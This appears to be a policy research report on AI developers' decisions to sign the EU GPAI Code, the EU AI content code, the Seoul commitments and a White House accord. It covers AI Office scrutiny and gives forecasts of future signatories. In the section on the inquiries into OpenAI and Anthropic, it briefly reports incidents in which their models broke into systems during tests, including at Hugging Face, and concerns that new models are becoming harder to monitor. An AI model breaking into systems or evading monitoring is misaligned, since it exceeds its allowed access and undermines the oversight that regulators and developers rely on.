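Cost doesn't seem to explain xAI's choice, because the one chapter it accepted, on safety, is the longest and probably the most expensive to follow. The safety chapter can't have deterred smaller developers either, because it doesn't apply to models without systemic risk. For the other refusals, we can't tell from the lists whether cost or copyright was the reason, because each firm that signed in full accepted both together. Low cost probably did help the AI content code recruit deployers. A news site that already labels its AI-generated images has little more to do, and it can tell its readers that it has signed.

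The codes also differed in legal timing. The duties behind the AI content code became enforceable within days of its first list of signatories, while the first GPAI signatories had a year before the Commission could fine anyone. The nearer threat of enforcement may have encouraged firms to sign the AI content code, but we can't measure its effect from only two codes that differ in so many other ways.

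### Whether signing reduces scrutiny

Until August 2026, the AI Office could deal with developers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since 2 August, it has been able to demand documents, test models and order changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules for testing and fining, which came into force on 10 August.

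The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler inferred from the requests that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed the GPAI Code or to follow its three chapters in another way. His company represents AI developers in the EU, so he has seen how the AI Office deals with them. If he is right, the AI Office judges all developers against the code, so a developer that refuses to sign avoids making a public promise but may have to do much the same work.

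#### How the Commission chose whom to question

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not question every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some of them in the preceding months.

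The Commission sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests. It therefore seems to have chosen companies by their conduct rather than by whether they had signed. The code's chapters don't cover the duty to publish the summary, so a signatory could have neglected it as easily as a non-signatory.

The Commission has not named the companies, but it confirmed that there were more than 30, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Virkkunen said they were located across the world. Even if every signatory, including xAI, received a request, at least nine of the companies had signed no part of the code. Some non-signatories must therefore have received requests, but it is unknown whether Meta, Nvidia or any of the Chinese developers on the panel were among them.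 When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately.

#### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has since put the most public pressure on two companies that signed the whole code. Its inquiries concern break-ins by their models, including the one at Hugging Face. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for these companies to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

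Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was still assessing their replies.

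Signing doesn't protect a company from questions after a serious incident. It might still reduce scrutiny in ordinary circumstances. These two cases can't rule that out, because the Commission had an obvious reason to question both companies whether or not they had signed.

A better test would compare OpenAI and Anthropic with a non-signatory that had a similar incident. Meta comes closest, since it refused to sign the code and disclosed an incident during testing. News reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic as having received the Commission's follow-up questions. If Meta received none, that would count against the idea that signing lowers scrutiny. But its incident may have been less serious, or the Commission could have questioned it privately.

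Settling the question would require the AI Office to publish more data. Innes and Sam could estimate how joining the 33/50 programme affected inspections because they had inspection records for members and non-members. A similar study of the GPAI Code would need the number and scope of requests to each developer, which the Commission has not released.

Signing probably changes the kind of scrutiny a company receives more than the amount. The Commission has promised to concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, so they know roughly what it will ask. They also give the AI Office more material to examine, such as their frameworks and model reports. Virkkunen's remark about close contact suggests that signing could lead to fewer formal requests, because the taskforce gives signatories regular meetings with the AI Office. But a company can talk to the AI Office without signing, and talking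 did not spare OpenAI or Anthropic such requests.

It is also unclear how much the AI Office can verify. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, according to a Euractiv headline, so he may have been complaining about how late the notice came.

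The investigations may also depend on whether the Act covers the two incidents, which signing the code can't settle. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that it applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could nonetheless count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Signatories of the code's safety chapter have promised to manage risks while they develop a model as well as after its release, but the code, by its own terms, does not create new obligations or extend existing ones. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission would have difficulty fining OpenAI or Anthropic merely for breaking a promise in the code.

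## The same developers compared across codes

Amazon and IBM have signed the GPAI Code but not the AI content code, while Meta has done the reverse. When a firm signs one code and declines another, the reason is more likely to be a difference between the codes, because the firm's size, home country and chief executive's politics are mostly unchanged. Differences in those factors could explain why two firms respond differently to the same code.

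The table compares the panel's decisions on four codes. The Seoul column combines the first 16 signatories, which the UK government announced in May 2024, with the four that MLex (2025) reported the following February. The EU columns follow the European Commission's lists, as they stood in September 2026 for the GPAI Code and on 18 November for the AI content code. In the last column, "not a guest" means that nobody from the company was on the list of 31 expected guests in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026).

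| Developer | Seoul commitments | GPAI Code | AI content code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a guest |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
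| IBM | Yes | Yes | No | Not a guest |
| Nvidia | Yes (2025) | No | No | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | No | Not a guest |
| MiniMax | Yes (2025) | No | No | Not a guest |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | Not a guest |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | Not a guest |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | Not a guest |
| Full signatures | 12 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Seven of the rows provide little evidence about the codes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all four, Mistral signed all three it is known to have had the chance to sign, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot signed none. The other eight rows are useful because those developers signed some codes and not others.

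Even for these eight, the political setting and the companies themselves changed between decisions, along with the code. The Seoul pledge and the accord came more than two years apart, under different American presidents. Rugaber and colleagues note that xAI was a separate company when it signed at Seoul and is now part of SpaceX. A missing signature can also mean several things. Meta announced that it was refusing the GPAI Code, but other firms may have ignored a code, postponed a decision or never received an invitation.

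### Pledges against codes tied to a law

Every panel member that signed any of the three later codes had also signed the Seoul pledge. Meta, Nvidia, Z.ai and MiniMax signed the pledge but not the GPAI Code, and xAI signed the pledge but accepted only one of the code's chapters. If each of these five had been equally likely to favor the pledge or the code, all five would have favored the same one about one time in 16.

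This counts against the prediction that codes tied to a law attract a larger share of the firms they cover than pledges do. But that prediction was about codes with similar obligations, and Seoul signatories set their own risk thresholds and promised nothing about copyright. The Seoul pledge is more comparable to the GPAI Code's safety chapter, since both commit signatories to a safety framework. xAI signed both. Meta had published a framework after Seoul and could have signed the safety chapter alone, but it didn't, and neither did Nvidia. The two promises covered much the same subject, but under the GPAI Code Meta and Nvidia would have had to report to a regulator. Tying a code to a law can therefore increase a firm's exposure as well as its legal benefit.

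Of the eight American companies with a senior figure at the lunch, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but not the GPAI Code, and Microsoft and Amazon did the opposite. A preference for lenient pledges could explain Meta's and Nvidia's choices, but not those of Microsoft and Amazon. Involvement in drafting explains the pattern somewhat better, since Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang both helped to prepare the accord.

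Attending the lunch was not enough to make a company sign. The chief executives of AMD and Broadcom, which compete with Nvidia in AI chips, were also on the guest list, but neither company signed. ServiceNow, a business software company that had signed the whole GPAI Code, did not sign either. But the accord was for companies that train and deploy frontier models, so these three may never have been candidates.

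The two EU codes allow the cleanest comparison because they share a convener and are tied to the same law. Eleven of the 15 developers treated them alike, with five signing both in full and six signing neither. Of the other four, three favoured the GPAI Code and one favoured the other code. If each were equally likely to favour either code, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. Most of these developers may have been deciding how closely to deal with the EU, and only a few seem to have weighed each text separately.

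### What the companies said and what they did

Google, Meta and xAI made overlapping complaints about the GPAI Code in July 2025 but reached three different decisions about signing it. Google signed every chapter, even though Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe, TechInformed reported. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the copyright provisions an "over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Meta also complained of over-reach and did not sign any of the chapters.

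A company's complaints about a code are a poor predictor of whether it will sign. Even a company that intends to sign has a reason to complain in public, because the regulator has yet to decide how strictly to interpret the code.

#### Meta and xAI

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said Meta refused to sign the EU code because it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

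The complaint about uncertainty seems odd, since a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the same law without the code as a guide. It makes more sense if Meta feared that the AI Office would interpret the code's vaguer commitments strictly and hold the company to them. The complaint about scope is hard to check against the Act because Kaplan didn't name the measures he meant.

Meta's later conduct is consistent with an objection to this particular code, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Meta signs codes that require little change and refuses those that require more. The AI content code covers a narrow set of duties, and Meta had already promised the White House in 2023 that it would label AI-made audio and images. Kaplan's statement doesn't show which explanation is right, because a firm that objects to the changes a code requires will usually cite a principle as well.

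xAI's stated reasons explain less of its conduct. The AI content code has no copyright terms, yet xAI hasn't signed it, although its Grok chatbot makes images. The two chapters that xAI declined and the AI content code all require some form of disclosure, about how a developer made its model or about which images and text the model produced. At the end of 2025 xAI also sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. A lawsuit costs more than a press statement, so it is better evidence that xAI really does object to such disclosure. Elon Musk's other technology company, X, had left the disinformation code in 2023, so his general attitude to European codes may matter too. That attitude can't be the whole explanation, since xAI did accept the safety chapter, with its reports to the AI Office.

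#### OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral

Kroet reported that OpenAI had said it would sign the GPAI Code once it was ready. In the same announcement, OpenAI called for Europe to focus less on regulation and more on building AI, so its reservation was about European policy in general, not a particular commitment. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained the power to fine, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the code. This is the company's own account of its compliance, but it suggests that OpenAI expected the regulator to judge it against the code.

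Microsoft gave a more specific motive. Before it signed, its president, Brad Smith, said the company welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry, in an interview reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. A pledge like the accord doesn't offer regular contact with a regulator. TechInformed noted that when Microsoft signed, its head of European government affairs added that the AI Act would benefit from simplification. This was a mild complaint about the law, which Microsoft would have to obey whether or not it signed.

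The French developer Mistral announced within days of the code's publication that it would sign. A week before publication, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined more than 40 other European business leaders in asking the Commission to delay parts of the AI Act by two years. Kaplan cited those business leaders' concerns when he explained Meta's refusal. Meta and Mistral therefore shared a complaint but made opposite decisions about signing. Mistral had more to gain from signing, because it sells mainly to European companies and public bodies and can hardly leave its home market to escape the Act.

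### Whether publishing weights discourages signing

All seven panel members that signed no part of the GPAI Code publish the weights of major models. Among the seven full signatories, only IBM and Mistral had made open models a central part of their business when the code opened for signature. Openness might therefore discourage signing, and the AI Act gives one possible reason.

#### The exemption for open models

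Article 53 exempts developers of qualifying open models from keeping technical documentation for the AI Office and from giving information to companies that build on the model. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The code's transparency chapter carries over the exemption, so signing adds no paperwork there for an exempt developer. But the exemption also reduces the legal benefit of signing, which is then mainly a simpler way to prove compliance on copyright. The developer would still take on the copyright commitments, which are the least popular and cover the subject that Google and xAI complained about.

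Not every model described as "open" qualifies. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or makes very large companies ask for separate permission. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request permission, so those models probably don't qualify.

Models with systemic risk lose the exemption altogether, which usually means those above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters in use by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six:

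- Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.
- DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion parameters for each one. This gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

When the code opened in 2025, the exemption could therefore have been a reason for DeepSeek to ignore much of it, but it was not a reason for Meta. The exemption becomes less relevant as developers train larger models. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is capable enough.

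#### Control after release

A developer that publishes weights can't take back the copies, fix them or see how people use them. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with a little further training. People who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the changes use a large amount of computation, and TechInformed reported that Commission insiders expected this to happen "rarely, if at all". Regulators may therefore turn to the original developer if something goes wrong with a modified model.

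Some promises in the safety chapter are risky for open-weight developers. Signatories commit to monitoring their models after release and reporting serious incidents, which is difficult for a company that has no contact with most of its users.

Two facts limit this argument. The drafters had allowed for part of the problem by ending the code's commitment to protect weights from theft once the developer publishes them. The Act also imposes similar duties on developers that don't sign, so refusing doesn't free a developer from responsibility for a model it can't recall.

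#### Revenue in Europe

A developer earns nothing directly when a European company downloads its free model, so a developer that relies on free downloads has few European customers to reassure and little income to lose by leaving the market. Yet the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is at least €15 million, almost four years of EU revenue for a firm that earns €4 million a year there.

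Such a firm might prefer to use its licence to restrict access to its models in Europe rather than sign a code. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withheld the models from companies based in the EU, three months before Meta refused the code.

Low revenue is a plausible reason for some Chinese developers not to sign, but it doesn't fit Meta, which earns billions of euros a year from advertising in Europe. The narrower point that applies to Meta is that little of this income came from selling models. Publishing weights doesn't necessarily lead to low revenue either. Mistral publishes weights and also sells access to its models and help with running them.

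#### Open-weight developers that signed

IBM and Mistral signed the whole GPAI Code. The European Commission's list shows that two smaller European companies that publish model weights did too: the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the French developer Pleias.

IBM's open Granite models are small and have a permissive licence, so IBM could have relied on the exemption instead of signing. Pleias trains its models on text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, so it can easily follow the copyright chapter. Its signature fits the prediction that firms sign when they already do most of what a code requires. Black Forest Labs has signed both EU codes. These cases show that developers can publish weights and accept the whole code, though none of these four was publishing models as large as Meta's when the code opened for signature.

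Article 50, on marking and labelling, has no exemption for open models, so the AI content code provides another test. If an exemption had kept open-weight developers out of the GPAI Code, more of them should have signed the AI content code than the GPAI Code. Two of the panel's nine open-weight developers signed each code. Meta and Mistral signed the AI content code, and IBM and Mistral signed the GPAI Code.

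The test is imperfect because Article 50 applies to providers of AI systems, and a company that only publishes weights may not be one. Anyone who downloads an open model may also be able to switch off the marks, which could make a developer reluctant to promise them. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the exemption explains much.

### Headquarters against openness

For this comparison, a developer counts as open-weight if publishing weights was central to its work on models when the GPAI Code opened in mid-2025. The open-weight developers are Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Mistral and the five Chinese developers. The other six kept their leading models closed. Mistral and Alibaba are borderline because both kept some of their best models closed.

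Where a developer is based and whether its models are open predict equally well whether it signed the GPAI Code. The rule that every developer outside China signs in full and no Chinese developer does is right for 12 of 15 developers and wrong for Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The rule that closed developers sign and open-weight developers don't is also right for 12, and wrong for IBM, Mistral and xAI.

Adding the Seoul pledge and the AI content code makes it possible to tell the two rules apart. The table leaves out the accord because nobody from China was invited.

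| Group | Seoul | GPAI Code, in full | AI content code | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, outside China (6) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Open-weight, outside China (4) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Open-weight, Chinese (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 15 (13%) |

In this panel, the location of a developer's headquarters separates signers from non-signers much better than openness does. Among developers based outside China, closed ones signed 83% of the time and open-weight ones 67%. Chinese open-weight developers signed 13% of the time.

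Including Seoul may exaggerate the difference, because the host governments approached companies individually and DeepSeek was still little known in May 2024. On the two EU codes alone, the signing rates are 75% for closed developers outside China, 50% for open-weight developers outside China and zero for Chinese developers. Where a developer is based still makes the larger difference, but openness may also have some effect.

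The numbers are too small for much confidence. Only two of the nine open-weight developers signed the GPAI Code in full, and both are outside China. If two of the nine had signed at random, both would have been non-Chinese one time in six. The evidence for a difference between closed and open-weight developers outside China is weaker still, since chance would produce a gap that large, in the same direction, one time in three. Combining several codes gives larger totals but adds less evidence than the same number of independent decisions would, because one company's decisions on different codes are related.

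The panel also has no Chinese developer that keeps most of its models closed, so it cannot show whether closed models make a Chinese firm more willing to sign. The closest example outside the panel is ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, which has kept the main models in its Doubao family closed. It appears neither on the GPAI Code's list nor among the providers on the European Commission's list for the AI content code. This suggests that where a firm is based matters more than whether its models are open, but the evidence comes from only one company.

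#### What a Chinese headquarters stands for

Chinese companies do sign voluntary codes. Besides the Seoul pledge and the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024, some have joined European codes. Alibaba belongs to the EU Cloud code, and the computer maker Lenovo has signed both sections of the AI content code.

Z.ai and MiniMax offer the best comparison, because both publish weights and both signed the Seoul pledge but neither EU code. Their openness and headquarters stayed the same, so neither factor alone can explain why they signed one and not the others. The Seoul pledge gave them recognition beside the best-known American developers, and no regulator could penalise them for falling short. By METR's count, neither company had published the promised safety framework by the end of 2025. They therefore gave up little by signing, and their signatures are weak evidence that either would accept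 a code that a regulator enforces.

A Chinese developer may also be reluctant to concede that EU law applies to it. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. That dispute concerned data protection, not the AI Act, but a company that denies being subject to one EU law would weaken its position by signing a voluntary code under another.

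So where a company is headquartered may matter partly because it reflects where the company sells and which governments it needs to satisfy. Lenovo and Alibaba's cloud business both have European customers to reassure. Companies without such customers have less reason to sign.

Selling to business customers may explain who signed the GPAI Code better than where a firm is based or how open its models are. For all seven full signatories, selling AI models, or access to them, to European businesses is a substantial part of their work. Some of those customers have their own duties under the Act and can ask suppliers to prove that they comply. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and Nvidia from chips. xAI sells access to its models on a smaller scale and signed one chapter. Alibaba is the clearest exception, since its cloud business has European customers and it signed nothing.

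This explanation is based on 15 decisions the companies had already made, and it is easy to find a rule that fits so few cases. Testing it properly would mean classifying developers outside the panel by their European business sales before checking whether they had signed.

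## A forecast of how many AI developers will sign

Another way to test these explanations is to predict decisions that the panel has not yet made. The central estimates for three such decisions are:

- Seven of the 15 developers will be full signatories of the GPAI Code at the end of 2027, the same number as now.
- If the next government pledge is open to the ten developers based outside China, seven or eight of them will sign it.
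- About four of the 15 would sign a new code with outside audits and penalties.

All the probabilities behind these numbers are this reference's own estimates. They start from the record of earlier codes and are then adjusted for each developer by judgement.

### What each question counts

The answer to the GPAI Code question is the number of panel members listed as signatories of every chapter in the European Commission's online list on 31 December 2027. xAI would not count if it still accepted only the safety chapter. If a revised code has replaced the present one by then, only signatures to the revised code count.

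The pledge question concerns the first AI safety pledge that a national government or the EU convenes after 6 December 2026. It resolves according to the convener's list of signatories. A developer counts as invited if the convener or a news organisation says it was invited, or if it took part in the meeting that produced the pledge.

The audit question concerns a hypothetical voluntary code from American, British or EU authorities, with yearly outside audits, fines for broken commitments, and no more legal benefit than the GPAI Code provides. If such a code opens before the end of 2028, its list of signatories six months later would settle the question. Otherwise, nobody can score this part of the forecast.

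### Base rates

Two EU codes provide a base rate (the frequency in similar past cases) for large firms leaving. The panel's seven full signatories of the GPAI Code stayed on the list for all 13 months from August 2025 to September 2026. Of the five large platform companies in the 2022 disinformation code, Twitter left after 11 months, and the other four were still filing reports 45 months after signing. Together, these firms had one exit in 282 months of membership, or 23.5 years, a rate of about 4% a year. The starting estimate is therefore a 95% chance that a current signatory of the GPAI Code will still be listed at the end of 2027, 15 months after the September list.

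This rate leaves out the eight small firms that disappeared from the GPAI list in 2026, because they probably never developed general-purpose models.

None of the panel's other eight developers signed the whole code in those 13 months. That doesn't mean the chance of signing is zero, so a common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary developer that signed and one that didn't, which gives an estimate of one in ten.

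The White House accord is one of two recent pledges. Six of the eight panel members that had a senior figure at the lunch signed it. The other pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came six weeks later, from a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten companies signed, including four from the panel: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk. The call also commits developers, researchers and governments to a common framework for evaluating frontier models (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

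Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. If France invited them, four of the six invited panel members signed, and the combined rate for the two pledges is ten of 14 (71%). If France also invited the other four developers based outside China, the combined rate is ten of 18 (56%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both pledges. Microsoft signed only in Paris, and Google and Meta signed only in Washington, so a developer's decision may depend heavily on who asks it to sign.

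A third text, the Dumfries House Principles, is not useful as a base rate. King Charles III presented it in London on 4 December. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the document has no list of signatories, and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the companies only as having helped to develop it. The principles also would not count as a government pledge, because a charity, the Ditchley Foundation, published them.

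The EU Cloud code is the closest precedent for the audit question because it combines audits with a sanction for breaking the code itself. However, it suits cloud companies better than the rest of the panel. Four of the 15 developers joined it (27%), compared with six for the White House accord (40%) and seven for the GPAI Code (47%).

### The GPAI Code question in full

The eight developers that have not signed the whole code each start with a 10% chance of signing it. The table adds or subtracts percentage points for the factors that seemed to matter in earlier decisions.

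| Developer | Start | Headquarters | EU sales | Earlier decisions | Copyright exposure | Legal benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 8% |
| Alibaba | 10 | −4 | +3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 7% |
| Meta | 10 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 5% |
| xAI | 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 5% |
| Z.ai | 10 | −4 | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 3% |
| MiniMax | 10 | −4 | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 3% |
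| Moonshot | 10 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 2% |
| DeepSeek | 10 | −4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1% |

Alibaba gains three points because its cloud business has European customers who care about compliance. Meta loses two because it refused the code publicly, which would make a reversal awkward. xAI loses the most on copyright because it is in court to avoid publishing a summary of its training data. DeepSeek has denied that another EU law applies to it. Most of these developers publish their model weights, so the exemption for open models reduces what they would gain from signing. xAI already has the legal benefit for the chapter it signed.

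Among the seven signatories, Mistral's probability rises to 98% because Europe is its home market, while the other six stay at 95%. OpenAI's European sales, for example, give it a reason to remain. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* lists EU countries among the company's top markets for subscribers.

#### Three events that could move several developers at once

Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of signatories even if the developers' decisions are related. But a range calculated as if the decisions were independent would be too narrow. A single call from the White House could affect six American signatories on the same day. Developers also watch each other, and the first large firm to leave would make it easier for the next. For example, TikTok made some of its promises under the disinformation code conditional on what similar services did.

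The forecast therefore includes three events that could happen by the end of 2027:

- **Strict EU enforcement (20%).** The Commission finds, at least provisionally, that a panel member has broken the AI Act. Non-signatories would have more reason to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic, the likeliest targets, would be slightly more likely to leave in protest.
- **A transatlantic trade dispute (10%).** The United States imposes tariffs on the EU expressly because of its digital rules. American companies would come under pressure to leave.
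- **A binding US law (10%).** Congress imposes safety duties on frontier developers. American companies would then have to do some of the code's work anyway, which would make signing cheaper.

The remaining 60% is the chance that none of these events happens. A trade dispute that coincides with another event counts as a trade dispute, and EU enforcement that coincides with a US law counts as EU enforcement. Each column gives the percentage chance that a developer is a full signatory.

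| Developer | None (60%) | EU enforcement (20%) | Trade dispute (10%) | US law (10%) | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Microsoft | 95 | 95 | 85 | 95 | 94 |
| IBM | 95 | 95 | 85 | 95 | 94 |
| Google | 95 | 95 | 75 | 95 | 93 |
| Amazon | 95 | 95 | 75 | 95 | 93 |
| OpenAI | 95 | 90 | 75 | 95 | 92 |
| Anthropic | 95 | 90 | 75 | 95 | 92 |
| Nvidia | 8 | 15 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
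| Alibaba | 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Meta | 5 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| xAI | 5 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Z.ai | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| MiniMax | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Moonshot | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected number | 7.02 | 7.34 | 5.90 | 7.10 | 6.98 |

Nvidia's weighted figure, for example, is 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 9%. The expected number for each event is the sum of its column divided by 100. Weighting these expected numbers the same way gives 4.21 + 1.47 + 0.59 + 0.71 = 6.98.

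If developers decide independently within each column, the chance of exactly seven full signatories is about 50%. The chance is 19% for six, 20% for eight, 6% for five or fewer, and 5% for nine or more. More than half of the 6% comes from the trade dispute. Six to eight signatories would therefore cover almost 90% of the outcomes. But developers also influence one another within each column, so a 90% range of five to nine is safer.

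Strict enforcement raises the expected number by only about 0.3, because no panel member signed as the AI Office's power to fine approached. Trade pressure is harder to predict than the table suggests. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in August 2025 the American administration accused the Commission of forcing US companies to sign. Six American panel members had signed the whole code anyway. Criticism alone evidently didn't stop them, but we don't yet know whether tariffs would weaken their commitment.

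### The next pledge and a code with penalties

The probabilities for the other two questions, in per cent, start from 71% for an invited developer and 27% for a panel member.

| Developer | Signs the next pledge, if invited | Signs a code with audits and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95 | 45 |
| Anthropic | 95 | 65 |
| Mistral | 90 | 40 |
| Google | 75 | 40 |
| Microsoft | 75 | 50 |
| IBM | 70 | 45 |
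| Meta | 65 | 15 |
| Nvidia | 65 | 20 |
| Amazon | 60 | 30 |
| xAI | 60 | 10 |
| Z.ai | 50 | 5 |
| MiniMax | 45 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 40 | 10 |
| Moonshot | 30 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 25 | 2 |

A developer's earlier signatures count most in forecasting whether it will sign the pledge, while EU sales, copyright and legal benefit matter little. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed earlier commitments in Seoul, Washington and Paris.

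The expected number of signatories depends on which developers the convener invites. If it invites the ten based outside China, the expected number is 7.5 (75%), with an 80% range of five to nine. If it invites only the eight that had someone at the White House lunch, the expected number is 5.9. If it invites all 15, the expected number rises to 9.4, but the share that signs falls to 63%. During a trade dispute, a European pledge might attract only five of the ten. A new US law would have less effect than a trade dispute, unless it made an American pledge pointless.

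When a code has penalties, the decision rule also includes a developer's exposure to them, and the estimates fall most for developers that have avoided regulators before. Anthropic has the highest probability of signing because it has called for stricter rules on itself and its rivals. Microsoft and IBM already accept outside audits in their cloud businesses. The expected number of signatories is 3.85, with an 80% range of one to seven. If signing also brought a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, the number might rise to about six. It would rise less if regulators made the code harder to join in return, as Coglianese and Nash would expect.

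The cost of audits is already falling for some developers. On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord's commitments, which originally had none. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, but there is no deadline for completing an audit. LaCasse calls the dates "binding deadlines" but adds that it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed one, so they aren't penalties in the sense used here. A developer already paying an auditor would find a new code cheaper to join, but it would still have to accept the fines.

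#### Frontier and open-weight subtotals

The frontier subtotal covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Including the three Chinese companies is a judgement call, since their best models are some months behind the leaders. The open-weight subtotal covers the same nine developers as the earlier comparison of headquarters and openness. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot count in both subtotals but only once in the total. Microsoft and Amazon are in neither subtotal.

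| Group | GPAI Code | Next pledge, if all 15 are invited | Code with audits and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (8) | 3.02 | 4.85 | 1.90 |
| Open-weight (9) | 2.28 | 4.80 | 1.45 |
| In both groups (4) | 0.19 | 1.60 | 0.30 |
| In neither group (2) | 1.87 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| Whole panel (15) | 6.98 | 9.40 | 3.85 |

IBM and Mistral account for 1.92 of the 2.28 signatures expected from open-weight developers on the GPAI Code, and the other seven developers account for the remaining 0.36.

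### Comparison with outside forecasts

The most relevant forecast that has resolved is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance* (RyanBeck, 2023). It concerned how many companies that had published safety policies before Britain's 2023 AI summit would say by the end of 2024 that they intended to follow the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. The answer was one, far below the uptake of the 2024 Seoul pledge, for which governments approached companies and published a list of their names. If the next pledge has no such list, the forecast of 7.5 out of ten could be much too high.

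In May 2026, Manifold's play-money market *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* gave a 63% chance of formal action against a frontier developer that year. A publicly announced request for information counted as formal action, and the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic appear to qualify. The EU enforcement scenario requires at least a provisional finding of a breach, so the market's 63% doesn't mean that 20% is too low for that scenario.

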